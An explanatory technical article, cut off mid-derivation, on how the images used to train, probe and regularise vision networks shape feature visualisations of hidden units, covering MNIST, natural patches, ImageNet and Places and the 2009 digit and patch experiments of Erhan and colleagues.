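# How the choice of training images affects visualisations of hidden units in neural networks

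## How hidden units are visualised and how image collections differ

Feature visualisation is a set of methods for finding out what the internal parts of an image-recognising neural network respond to, by choosing or making pictures that activate them strongly. Such a network turns the pixels of an image into an answer, such as the label "seven" or "bedroom", and computes thousands of intermediate numbers along the way. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning in advance, so researchers have to investigate what each one represents, much as neuroscientists investigate brain cells. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a certain angle. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the methods for artificial networks back to that experiment.

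Researchers first tried many of these methods on handwritten digits, all the same size and centred in the image, or on tiny patches cut from photographs. Ordinary photographs are larger and far less uniform, so a method that gives clean pictures for digits may not do so for photographs. A clean picture may also reflect the uniformity of the training images rather than the network itself.

### Layers, units and receptive fields

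A network computes in layers. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, worked with layers of a common early kind:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(Wx + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

Here x is the list of inputs, which are the pixels for the first layer and the outputs of the layer below for every other layer. W is a table of weights with one row for each unit, and b holds each unit's bias, a constant. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and its bias, and passes the sum through the sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. A hidden unit is a unit between the network's input and output, and its value for a given image is its activation. Erhan and colleagues use the sum before the sigmoid as the activation. This does not change which image gives the highest activation, because the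 sigmoid always rises with its input.

Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps until the network does its task well on a collection of images called the training set. Visualisation usually starts after training, with the weights fixed.

In the fully connected layer described above, every unit has its own weight for every input. For an image of 28×28 pixels, a first-layer unit therefore has 784 weights, one for each pixel. If the large weights lie along a vertical line near the left edge, the unit responds to a pen stroke there but does not respond to the same stroke ten pixels further right. A convolutional layer instead slides small filters, of perhaps 5×5 weights, across the image. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, which gives a map of activations. Here, a filter and its map count as one unit, also called a channel. To rank images by how strongly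 they activate such a unit, researchers have to reduce the map to a single number, such as its highest value or its average.

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect its activation. For a fully connected unit, this is the entire image. For a convolutional unit, it grows with depth. A 5×5 filter in the first layer covers 5×5 pixels, and a 5×5 filter on top of it covers 9×9. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that in deep networks the influence of pixels across the receptive field approaches a bell curve, strong in the middle and weak towards the border, so the effective region is only a fraction of the full field. A picture that fills the full field can therefore contain much that hardly affects the unit's activation.

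### Three ways to picture a unit

The simplest way to visualise a first-layer unit is to display its weights as an image. Each weight corresponds to a pixel, so 784 weights make a 28×28 image, bright where the weight is positive and dark where it is negative. Erhan and colleagues note that these images often look like pen strokes when the network was trained on digits, and like edges when it was trained on patches of natural photographs. This method doesn't work directly for second-layer units, because their weights multiply the outputs of other units instead of pixels. One can still add up the first-layer images in proportion to a second-layer unit's weights, but the sum leaves out the sigmoid between the layers.

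Top-activating images can be used to visualise units at any depth. The researcher runs a collection of images, the probe set, through the trained network, records the unit's activation for each, and looks at the images with the highest activations, commonly the top nine. Because these images are real, they are easy to look at but hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a unit's top image shows a bird on a branch, the researcher cannot tell from that image alone whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. It is also unclear how many images to keep, or how to work out what they have in common. The top nine may all be of one kind even when the unit responds to several visibly different kinds, called its facets. Nguyen and colleagues mention one face-detecting unit that responded to both human and lion faces. Finally, the probe set may not contain the image that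 would activate the unit most.

Activation maximisation, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in their 2009 experiments on digits and natural patches, drops the collection and builds the image from scratch. It looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \,:\, \lVert x \rVert = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

where h with the indices i and j is the activation of unit i in layer j, θ stands for all the frozen weights and biases, and ‖x‖ is the norm of the image: the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The constant ρ fixes that norm. Without some such limit the problem has no sensible answer for a first-layer unit, since doubling every pixel doubles the weighted sum and one could go on for ever.

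A two-pixel example shows the effect of limiting the image's norm. Suppose a first-layer unit has weights 3 and 4 and a bias of zero, and the norm is limited to 1. An image with pixel values 0 and 1 gives an activation of 4. The best image has pixel values 0.6 and 0.8 and gives 5. These values are the weights scaled down to the permitted norm. With any number of pixels, activation maximisation for a first-layer unit likewise returns an image of its weights.

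For deeper units no such shortcut exists and a computer has to search. Erhan and colleagues start from an image of random pixels, each between 0 and 1. They compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter, and move the image a small step in that direction:

$$x \leftarrow x + \varepsilon \, \frac{\partial h_{ij}(\theta, x)}{\partial x}$$

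The number ε sets the step size. After each step they rescale the image to the norm ρ, which they set to the average norm of the images in the data set. They repeat this cycle until the activation barely increases. The procedure does not keep the pixels within the range of a real image. When they forced the pixels to stay between 0 and 1 on digits, the results were worse.

The search only moves towards images that activate the unit more strongly, so it can end on a local maximum, an image that no small change improves even though a quite different image would produce a higher activation. Different random starts may therefore give different pictures for one unit. The researcher can show them all, average them or keep the one with the highest activation.

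The core of the method has changed little since. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses the same uphill steps, without the fixed norm, on the channels of convolutional networks and on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that treats an image as a sequence of patches. The main change is the use of image priors, which are penalties, transformations or image generators added to the search to keep the synthesised image looking like a natural one. Without a prior, the method tends to produce fine-grained noise on networks for photographs, which excites the unit strongly but looks like nothing recognisable.

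### Four image collections

MNIST is the standard collection of handwritten digits, and its makers removed much of the variation between images. According to *The MNIST Database* by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, the digits come from US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. The makers scaled each digit to fit a box of 20×20 pixels without changing its proportions. They then computed its centre of mass, roughly the average position of the ink, and shifted the digit to put this point at the centre of a 28×28 field. The box itself can therefore end up slightly off-centre. A 7, for example, has much of its ink at the top, so its box sits slightly low. The background has the value 0, and *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) points to a margin along the edges that is blank in every image.

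Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the lost processing steps and found a rounding error that leaves the average digit's centre of mass half a pixel from the true centre. Training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test images, which suggests that a classifier can come to rely closely on alignment when its training images are consistently aligned.

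Images like these, with centred objects of uniform size, are aligned images. Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors*, list scale, rotation, distance from the centre and background as ways digit images can vary. In MNIST, scale, position and background are nearly constant, while slant and handwriting vary. Larochelle and colleagues built harder versions by rotating the digits through arbitrary angles and by filling the background with noise or parts of photographs. None of their digit sets changes the digit's position or size, so they are more varied than MNIST but not much less aligned.

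Natural image patches are simple for a different reason, which is that each is too small to hold much more than a piece of edge or some texture. The usual source is a set of ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512×512 pixels. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) used these photographs after whitening them, which reduces the broad, gradual changes of brightness that account for most of the contrast in a natural scene, so that finer detail counts as well. Olshausen and Field then cut out patches of 16×16 pixels, each about a thousandth of a photograph. Erhan and colleagues used patches of 12×12. The patches are not centred on anything, and an edge can cross them at any place and angle.

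ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted by the nouns of WordNet, a dictionary database. Most research uses the subset of 1,000 classes from an annual recognition contest, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The builders typed the name of each class into several image search engines, in English and in languages such as Chinese and Italian, and paid online workers to confirm that each image contained the object. They encouraged the workers to accept cluttered scenes and partly hidden objects. Many of the 1,000 classes are narrow, including 120 breeds of dog.

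People tend to centre what they photograph, and a search for "whippet" mostly finds photographs in which a whippet is the intended subject. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured this effect in *Corner Cases*, using bounding boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects. Most objects lie near the centre of the image, hardly any lie in the corners, and they fill about half the image on average. Russakovsky and colleagues give a lower figure, 35.8% for the average class. Both figures are based on bounding boxes, and the difference may come from how they were averaged, since a photograph with several small fish counts for more in an average over fish than in an average over photographs.

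The 20×20 box that holds an MNIST digit also takes up about half the image. ImageNet objects are therefore not meaningfully smaller than digits, but their sizes vary more. In classes such as T-shirt and manhole cover, the object fills more than half the image on average, while Russakovsky and colleagues report an average of 24.1% for the 537 classes with the smallest objects.

The measured strength of the centring depends on the method. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) compares how accurately networks classify an image from its middle and from an off-centre part. On ImageNet and two of its offshoots, accuracy is only about 1 to 5 percentage points lower at the worst off-centre position. On two other test collections, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, it is around 25 and 23 points lower. The small drop on ImageNet does not contradict the rectangles, because an object that covers half the picture can have its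 midpoint near the centre and still reach well into an off-centre crop. ImageNet is best thought of as loosely aligned, much less so than MNIST but more so than a random sample of what a camera might see.

In *Places*, Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2018) call ImageNet object-centric. They built the Places database partly to balance it with photographs of scenes, such as kitchens, coasts and forest paths. They combined scene names with 696 adjectives ("messy kitchen", "misty coast") to get more varied results from search engines, and had online workers check the candidates. The full database has 10,624,928 photographs in 434 classes. Each label names only the place, and the bed, lamp and window in a bedroom can be anywhere in the photograph and of any size.

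In another version of the same paper, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) tested whether the Places photographs are more varied. Workers saw pairs of images of the same type of scene, drawn from Places, ImageNet and an older scene collection, SUN, and picked the pair that looked most alike. They picked a SUN pair in 50% of trials, an ImageNet pair in 33% and a Places pair in 17%. This is decent evidence for the 88 scene classes that the three collections share, but it has little bearing on ImageNet's dogs and tools. The test also leaves out roughly three million photographs that the builders later added from candidates a trained network could already classify with confidence. These photographs may well be more typical of their class than the rest.

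The counts in the table come from LeCun, Erhan, Russakovsky, Zhou and their colleagues. For Places, the table lists the two subsets that researchers usually train networks on.

| Collection | Training images | Classes | Where objects lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 10 | Centred by mass, one size |
| Natural patches (2009 selection) | 100,000 | None | No whole objects, cuts at arbitrary places |
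| ImageNet, contest subset | 1,281,167 | 1,000 | Mostly near the centre, sizes vary |
| Places205 | 2,448,873 | 205 | Many per image, anywhere |
| Places365-Standard | 1,803,460 | 365 | Many per image, anywhere |

### Where image data enter a visualisation

Images can influence a visualisation at three points, which the formula for activation maximisation helps to distinguish. The training set determines the weights, θ, and therefore what the unit responds to. This affects every visualisation method, because all of them are applied to the trained unit.

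The probe set matters for top-activating images. In effect the researcher solves the same maximisation problem but allows only the images in the collection as candidates:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in P} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

with P for the probe set. Suppose a unit responds to the faces of dogs, and somebody probes it with photographs of empty rooms. The winners will be whatever in those rooms comes closest to a dog's face, perhaps a patterned cushion, and an observer could easily write the unit down as a cushion detector. The unit has not changed at all.

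The third point is the image prior. A common form subtracts a penalty R(x), large for unnatural images, so that the search maximises

$$h_{ij}(\theta, x) - R(x)$$

Some priors, such as a slight blur after every step, need no image collection. Others are based on data, such as the average of many training photographs or a generator network trained to produce pictures like those in ImageNet. If ImageNet's pictures of dogs show one dog in the middle, such a generator may well draw one dog in the middle, whether or not the unit's activation depends on the position or number of dogs. Even the original 2009 method, which has no prior in this sense, uses one number from the data set, the norm ρ.

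In practice, the same image collection is often used to train the network, probe its units and train the image generator. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, study units of CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they compare the nine ImageNet validation photographs that activate it most strongly with images synthesised by a generator that was also trained on ImageNet. The two sets look alike, but some of the likeness may come from their shared source, so the two methods do not independently confirm each other. Separating the influence of each collection requires an experiment that changes one and keeps the others fixed, for example by training the same architecture on new images, or by keeping the trained network and changing the probe set.

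## How training images shape the pattern a unit prefers

For a first-layer unit, activation maximisation returns an image of the unit's weights, so explaining the image requires explaining how training produced those weights.

### Weights as sums of training images

The reason is that the activation, leaving out the bias, depends on an angle:

$$w \cdot x = |w|\,|x|\cos\varphi$$

Here |w| and |x| are norms, and φ is the angle between the weights and the image if one treats both as arrows in a space with one dimension per pixel. With the norm of the image fixed at r, the activation is highest when the two arrows point the same way:

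$$x^* = r\,\frac{w}{|w|}$$

The weights come from gradient descent. For each training image, the computer calculates the loss, a number that is larger the worse the network's answer is, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. For a single linear unit with no layers above it, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the step as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\, e_t\, x_t$$

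where α is the step size and e is the error, the unit's output minus the correct answer. Each step adds a multiple of the training image to the weights. The same holds for a first-layer unit inside a larger network, except that e becomes the rate at which the loss rises with the unit's activation. Adding up all the steps gives

$$w_{\text{final}} = w_{\text{start}} + \sum_i c_i\, x_i$$

The coefficient c of an image adds up the contributions of all the training steps that used it. It is positive if, on balance, a higher activation for that image lowered the loss. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) gives the same result for linear models, but without the starting term, so the weights are just a weighted sum of the training images.

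The coefficients depend on the task and on all the other units, so the formula limits which patterns a given unit can learn but does not predict which one it will learn. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) shows that if a network has a fully connected first layer whose random starting weights favour no direction, the trained network depends on the training images only through their dot products. The dot product of two images is found by multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the results. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way leaves all dot products unchanged, so the network would learn just as well from the scrambled images, and its weight images would be scrambled too. Such a layer has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so any strokes or edges in its weights come from the training images.

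### Pixels that are always blank

If a pixel is 0 in every training image, every term in the sum is 0 at that pixel, so its weight keeps its random starting value. For example, a set of four-pixel images might have two outer pixels that are always blank, like the margin of an MNIST digit. One training image might be (0, 1, 1, 0), with a final coefficient of 2, and another might be (0, 1, 0, 0), with a final coefficient of −1.

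| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| After adding 2 × (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| After adding −1 × (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Best image of norm 1 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.09 |

In the best image, pixel 4 is twice as bright as pixel 1, but the difference is meaningless because neither pixel ever carried any ink. These two outer pixels also hardly affect the unit's activation, which is 2.26 for the best image and 2.25 for the best image with a blank margin. The margin of a real weight image is also random grey, and it is more visible when the learned weights are smaller relative to the starting weights.

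In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) extend the argument from single pixels to patterns. If two pixels always have the same brightness, no training image contains a difference between them, so the difference between their weights never changes. To see how much of image space the training images leave nearly empty, they used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns along which a collection varies most. In MNIST, 86 of 784 possible patterns account for 90% of the variation. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, 98 of 3,072 do. The remaining patterns together account for only 10% of the variation, so training changes the weights along them slowly, and much of the starting noise may survive.

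The effect depends on blank pixels having the value 0. Researchers often subtract the average brightness of the whole collection from every pixel, which gives all blank pixels the same negative value. Training then shifts all their weights by the same amount, so the differences between the weights stay random. With a blank value of −0.1 and the same coefficients as before, the outer weights in the example would become 0 and 0.1. Adding noise to the training images does remove the effect, because the noise also changes pixels in the margin. Erhan and colleagues trained one of their two kinds of network this way, to restore images in which they had set randomly chosen pixels to 0 or 1.

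Weight decay also cleans up the margin. It adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which pulls every weight towards zero. Melamed and colleagues show that with step size η and penalty strength λ, the weight of an always-blank pixel after T steps is

$$w_T = (1 - \eta\lambda)^T\, w_0$$

With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a weight-decay coefficient of λ = 0.001, a margin weight that starts at 0.2 falls to about 0.07 after 10,000 steps and to about 0.001 after 50,000. The penalty shrinks the other weights too, but the training images keep adding to them. A clean margin can therefore be a result of weight decay, and is weak evidence of what the unit has learned.

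Smaller starting weights have much the same effect. Melamed and colleagues reduced MNIST digits to their 32 leading patterns and trained three-layer networks on them, dividing the first layer's starting weights by various factors. When the starting weights were smaller, it took a larger change outside the 32 patterns to alter the network's answer. The starting weights made almost no difference to the size of the change needed within the 32 patterns.

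### Why alignment matters

Where the pixels do vary, the learned pattern depends on which of them vary together. This is measured by the covariance of two pixels, which is the product of each pixel's difference from its own average, averaged over all images. The table C contains the covariances of all pairs of pixels.

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, calculated the average change in a single unit's weights as it learns to distinguish two classes of images. One part of this change is proportional to Cw, the covariance matrix C multiplied by the weights w. Repeating such a step many times favours the pattern that C enlarges most, the leading principal component. In a classifier, each class has its own covariance matrix and its own coefficient, so this is only a tendency.

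Suppose the training images all show the shape (1, 1, 0, 0) in the same place and only its brightness varies, with variance v. Then

$$C = v\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix} = 2v\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

C doubles the shape (times v) and turns every pattern at right angles to it into zero. The leading component is the object itself.

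Now keep the brightness at 1 and shift the shape evenly around a ring, so that (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1) are equally common. Every pixel has an average of 0.5 and is always 0.5 above or below it. Pixel 1 has a covariance of 0.25 with itself. It agrees with each neighbour in half of the images and disagrees in the other half, which gives 0. It is always the opposite of pixel 3, which gives −0.25. The first row of C is therefore (0.25, 0, −0.25, 0), and each further row is the one above it moved along by one pixel:

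$$C = \begin{pmatrix}0.25&0&-0.25&0\\0&0.25&0&-0.25\\-0.25&0&0.25&0\\0&-0.25&0&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying C by either (1, 0, −1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, −1) gives half the original pattern, and no pattern is scaled by a larger factor. Both patterns are waves that rise and fall once around the ring.

Four pixels are too few to tell a wave from an object, though. The sum of the two waves, (1, 1, −1, −1), is also a leading component, and it looks like the original shape on a dark background. On a ring of eight pixels, with the object still two pixels wide, the leading component is

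$$(1,\ 0.71,\ 0,\ -0.71,\ -1,\ -0.71,\ 0,\ 0.71)$$

or a shifted copy of it. It stretches around the entire ring and no longer resembles the object.

The lecture notes *Stationarity* (2020) prove the general result that if the covariance of two pixels depends only on the distance between them around such a ring, the principal components are sinusoidal waves. This is because multiplying a pattern by C adds up shifted copies of it, and shifted copies of a wave add up to a wave of the same frequency. In two dimensions, the waves are gratings, which are regular stripes across the whole image. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, note that other sets of components may be equally valid, as in the four-pixel case.

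Real image collections give results similar to these examples. Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Face Recognition Using Eigenfaces*, calculated the principal components of sixteen upright faces photographed at the same size and under the same lighting. The components look like ghostly whole faces and do not necessarily pick out eyes or noses. A recognition system built on them identified 96% of faces correctly when only the lighting differed from the training images, 85% when the head was turned differently and 64% when the face was a different size. Accuracy fell because the components depend on the pixels of one face lining up with the pixels of another.

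CIFAR-10 lies between the two extremes. Its principal components look like waves with some additional structure, according to *Stationarity*. *Stationarity* attributes this structure to pixels near the border, which vary together over longer distances because many of the photographs show a central object on a uniform background.

### Edges from natural patches

Aligned images favour templates of whole objects, and unaligned images favour gratings, at least when learning depends on covariance alone. Natural image patches are unaligned, and Olshausen and Field found that the principal components of 8×8 pixel patches are spread over the whole patch. Covariance alone therefore doesn't explain edge detectors, which respond to an edge in one small area.

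Covariance carries no information about edges. One can describe any image as a sum of waves, and an edge appears where waves of many frequencies line up. Olshausen and Field shifted the waves at random while keeping the strength of each. This destroyed the edges but left the covariance unchanged, and the principal components looked identical to those of the original images. In a companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), they tried to recreate a picture of squiggly lines from its statistics. Matching the statistics of all pairs of pixels up to eight pixels apart did not bring back the lines, but matching those of 3×3 pixel blocks did.

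Their alternative was sparse coding. It describes each patch I as a sum of patterns φ, each multiplied by an amount a, and adjusts the patterns and amounts to minimise

$$E = \sum_{\text{pixels}}\Big(I - \sum_i a_i\varphi_i\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many patterns at once. The constant λ balances the two, and σ sets the scale of the amounts. One choice for S is the absolute value. With σ = 1, using two patterns by an amount of 1 each gives a penalty of 2, while using one pattern by 1.41, which has the same norm, gives a penalty of only 1.41. The method therefore favours patterns that each account for much of a patch on their own.

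Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on their 16×16 patches, with about 400,000 presentations. Nearly all the patterns became short edges or bars, each confined to one part of the patch, with its own direction and scale. They also ran the method on artificial images. Images made of a few bright pixels produced single-pixel patterns, those made of a few gratings produced gratings, and those made of a few short striped patches produced short striped patches. The algorithm was the same each time, so the differences must come from the images.

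Sparse coding has a built-in preference for few active patterns, which ordinary classifiers lack. Ingrosso and Goldt showed that the training images can be enough to produce localised weights without this preference. They trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden units to distinguish two kinds of synthetic 28×28 image, one with finer structure than the other. The images had sharp edges, and position carried no information. About half of the units learned weights concentrated in one small area, and the rest learned wave-like patterns. Ingrosso and Goldt then replaced the images with blurry ones from a Gaussian distribution, which is completely determined by its averages and covariances. The covariances were the same as before, but every unit now learned wave-like patterns.

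They measured the concentration of a unit's weights as

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\big(\sum_i w_i^2\big)^2}$$

This measure equals 1 if only one weight is non-zero and 1/784 if all 784 weights are equally large. It began to rise on the sharp images only after a first phase in which the network learned from covariance alone, and it stayed close to zero throughout training on the Gaussian images.

This comparison isolates the cause well, but the images were artificial. Ingrosso and Goldt acknowledge that fully connected networks trained to classify real images had not developed such local, repeated filters without special techniques. Sharp structure also does not always produce local filters. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) analysed a single unit on the same kind of task and found that images whose pixels take only two extreme values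 favour concentrated weights most strongly. They predict no concentration for one family of non-Gaussian images, which includes Gaussian images whose overall contrast varies at random.

### Convolutional filters

In a convolutional layer, the sum of training images becomes a sum of patches, because the same filter is applied at every position. A 5×5 filter has 24×24 = 576 positions in a 28×28 image. Its top-left weight is applied to the pixels in rows and columns 1 to 24, and its bottom-right weight to those in rows and columns 5 to 28. Both ranges include the middle 20×20 pixels, where most of an MNIST digit lies, so no weight covers only the blank margin. As the filter moves across the image, a pen stroke appears at every offset within it, even if the digit is always in the same place. Centring the digits should therefore matter little in early convolutional layers.

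The alignment of the training images should matter more in later convolutional layers. A unit with a 24×24-pixel receptive field has only 25 positions in a 28×28 image, and a centred digit is never more than two pixels from the middle of the field, horizontally or vertically. A fully connected layer on top has a separate weight for each position, so the argument about aligned images applies in full there.

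### Deeper units and unfamiliar images

A second-layer unit's weights are still a starting value plus a weighted sum, but the sum is over first-layer activations instead of images. The image that activates the unit most is no longer a scaled copy of any weights, and it may look nothing like the training images.

In a small example with two-pixel images, the second pixel is 0 in every training image. The network uses ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. First-layer unit A has weights (1, 0.3), unit B has weights (−1, 2), and a second-layer unit adds their outputs. For a training image (b, 0) with positive b, A outputs b and B outputs 0, so the second-layer unit appears to detect brightness in pixel 1. But among all images of norm 1, (1, 0) gives an activation of 1 and (0, 1) gives 2.3. A search that starts near (1, 0) stops at a local maximum of 1.04,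 while one that starts near (0, 1) reaches the higher peak of 2.3. The top-activating training images would therefore be bright only in pixel 1, while the best synthesised image would be bright only in pixel 2.

Training does not correct this, because B is inactive for every training image and small changes to its weights therefore do not affect the loss. Fixing the norm does not help either, since both images have the same norm.

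Melamed and colleagues prove that the gradient itself leads away from the training images. They consider a network with m hidden ReLU units and d pixels, trained without weight decay on images that leave ℓ of the d directions completely unused. At an image for which k of the units are active, the part of the output's gradient that lies in the unused directions almost certainly has a norm of at least

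$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

If half of the units are active and half of the directions are unused, this is 0.35. The output, like the input to a second-layer unit, is a weighted sum of hidden units, and activation maximisation follows this kind of gradient. Less varied training images make ℓ larger, and more of the search then takes place where training had no influence.

Melamed and colleagues also prove that a small change in these directions can reverse the network's answer, but only if the unused directions greatly outnumber the hidden units. For 784-pixel images, their condition allows at most three hidden units. The evidence for larger networks is experimental.

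In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built circuits into networks that classify photographs. These circuits made feature visualisation show arbitrary pictures unrelated to how the networks normally process natural images. This does not prove that visualisations of ordinary networks are misleading in the same way, but they also found that unaltered networks process synthesised images very differently from natural ones.

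## The 2009 comparison of handwritten digits and natural image patches

In 2009, researchers commonly displayed the first-layer weights of a network but rarely looked at what deeper units responded to. Erhan and colleagues tried three methods of visualising deeper units, on networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural photographs. With both collections, the search for the image that most activated a unit usually ended at the same pattern wherever it started. When they enlarged the patches from 12×12 to 20×20 pixels, different starting points no longer usually led to the same pattern. They suspected that the methods had worked only because the images were simple.

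### Images and networks

The digits came from an extended version of MNIST, with 2.5 million images of 28×28 pixels made by randomly bending and stretching the originals. The program also shifts the digits, so they are slightly less aligned than those in MNIST. The 100,000 patches came from the whitened photographs of Olshausen and Field.

Erhan and colleagues trained two kinds of network, each with three hidden layers. Both learn one layer at a time, without labels. Once a layer is trained, its weights stay fixed and its outputs become the training data for the next layer.

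A deep belief net is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine has a layer of inputs and a layer of hidden units that are either on or off, and it uses the same weights in both directions. Given an image, each hidden unit switches on with a probability equal to the sigmoid of its weighted sum. Given the hidden units, the machine can generate an image in the same way. Training compares the two directions. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2008), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, give the change in each weight as

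$$\Delta w_{ij} = \alpha\big(\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{recon}}\big)$$

where v is an input pixel, h a hidden unit and α the step size. The angle brackets stand for averages, over training images in one case and over the machine's reconstructions of them in the other. A weight grows if its pixel and its unit are on together more often for real images than for reconstructions.

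A stacked denoising autoencoder learns to restore an image x from a damaged copy x̃, with randomly chosen pixels set to 0 or 1. A layer computes its activations h from x̃ in the usual way. For digits, it then uses the same weights in reverse, with new biases c, to reconstruct the image:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W^{\mathsf T}h + c)$$

Training adjusts W, b and c until the reconstruction x̂ is close to the undamaged image. Copying the input would reproduce the damage, so the layer has to use regularities in the images, such as the continuity of pen strokes.

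### Clamped samples and weighted filters

For each unit in the second and third layers, Erhan and colleagues ran activation maximisation from nine random images and kept the result with the highest activation. This rule at least prevents researchers from choosing the most appealing image. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies activation maximisation to a model of brain responses. For a brain region that responds to faces, the run with the highest activation did not clearly produce the most face-like image.

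The second method works only for the deep belief net, because it needs a network that can generate images. The researcher fixes (clamps) one unit to "on" and leaves the other units in its layer free. The network then repeatedly resamples this layer and the one below it from each other, and after every 100 rounds it passes the result down to the pixels to produce an image. The researcher can look at many of these images or at their average.

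The third method, the weighted sum of first-layer weight images (filters), comes from Lee and colleagues. They trained their networks on 14×14 natural patches with a penalty that kept most hidden units off most of the time. Most second-layer weights ended up close to zero, so a few filters were enough to describe a unit, and many of the sums looked like contours or corners. Lee and colleagues also tested the units with drawn angles. Four typical units responded most when the lines of the angle matched their strongest filters, which suggests that the pictures were roughly right. Erhan and colleagues used no such penalty and added up the 100 strongest filters, a number they chose by eye.

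Clamped sampling and activation maximisation answer different questions, as Bayes' rule makes clear:

$$P(\text{on} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{on})\,P(\text{on})}{p(x)}$$

Sampling draws images from p(x | on), so it mostly produces images that are common when the unit is on. Activation maximisation searches for the image with the highest P(on | x), even if that image is very rare. Suppose a unit is on 10% of the time. A complete 7 has probability 0.02 overall and 0.03 when the unit is on, while an isolated stroke has probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0005. Sampling therefore produces the 7 sixty times as often as the stroke. But the unit switches on with probability 0.15 for the 7 and 0.5 for the stroke, so activation maximisation ranks the stroke higher.

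Erhan and colleagues found the same contrast. Clamped samples looked like training images, while activation maximisation produced what looked more like parts of images. They argue that the parts may describe the unit better, because the samples also depend on all the units left free. The two methods should agree if nearly all the samples for a unit are close to one image.

### What the units looked like

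For digits, some third-layer patterns resembled whole digits. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) describe a progression in a deep belief net from strokes in the first layer to parts of digits in the second and entire digits in the third.

For natural patches, the results depended on the network. The autoencoder had small, local edges in its first layer and more complicated patterns, including corners, in its second and third. The deep belief net had no clean edges in its first layer, but its second had a mixture of local edges and gratings. One would expect both patterns from unaligned patches. Erhan and colleagues point out that they might have dismissed this network as a poor model of natural images if they had looked only at its first layer.

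Most of the nine starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the final activations were also close. This surprised Erhan and colleagues, because a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels and could easily have many local maxima. However, they show these results for only four units per collection, all from the third layer of the autoencoder, and do not count how many units behaved this way. In 2010, they again found nearly the same pattern from most starts, this time in a deep belief net trained on digits.

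They also compared some units to complex cells, cells in the visual cortex that respond to stripes at a certain angle wherever the bright and dark bands fall. Many images activate such a unit equally well, so different starting points should produce shifted versions of the stripes, and a single picture would not show this. *Diverse feature visualizations* (2018) reports nearly perfect invariance of this kind for some early units of VGG-19, a network for photographs.

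Clamped samples gave a similar result to the nine starts. For patches, the samples for one unit all showed roughly the same pattern. For digits, each unit's samples fell into one or two groups, and their average looked like a digit or two overlapping digits.

As a further check, Erhan and colleagues fed each unit's best image to the other units. Once they corrected for units that respond strongly to almost everything, the images mostly activated the unit they were made for, so the patterns were fairly specific, at least among the units tested.

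### Why many starts can lead to one pattern

A formula in the 2009 report suggests one reason for the agreement between starts. If a second-layer unit has weights v and the first-layer units have filters w and biases b, the gradient that activation maximisation follows is

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x} = \sum_k v_k\, s_k(1 - s_k)\, w_k, \qquad s_k = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$$

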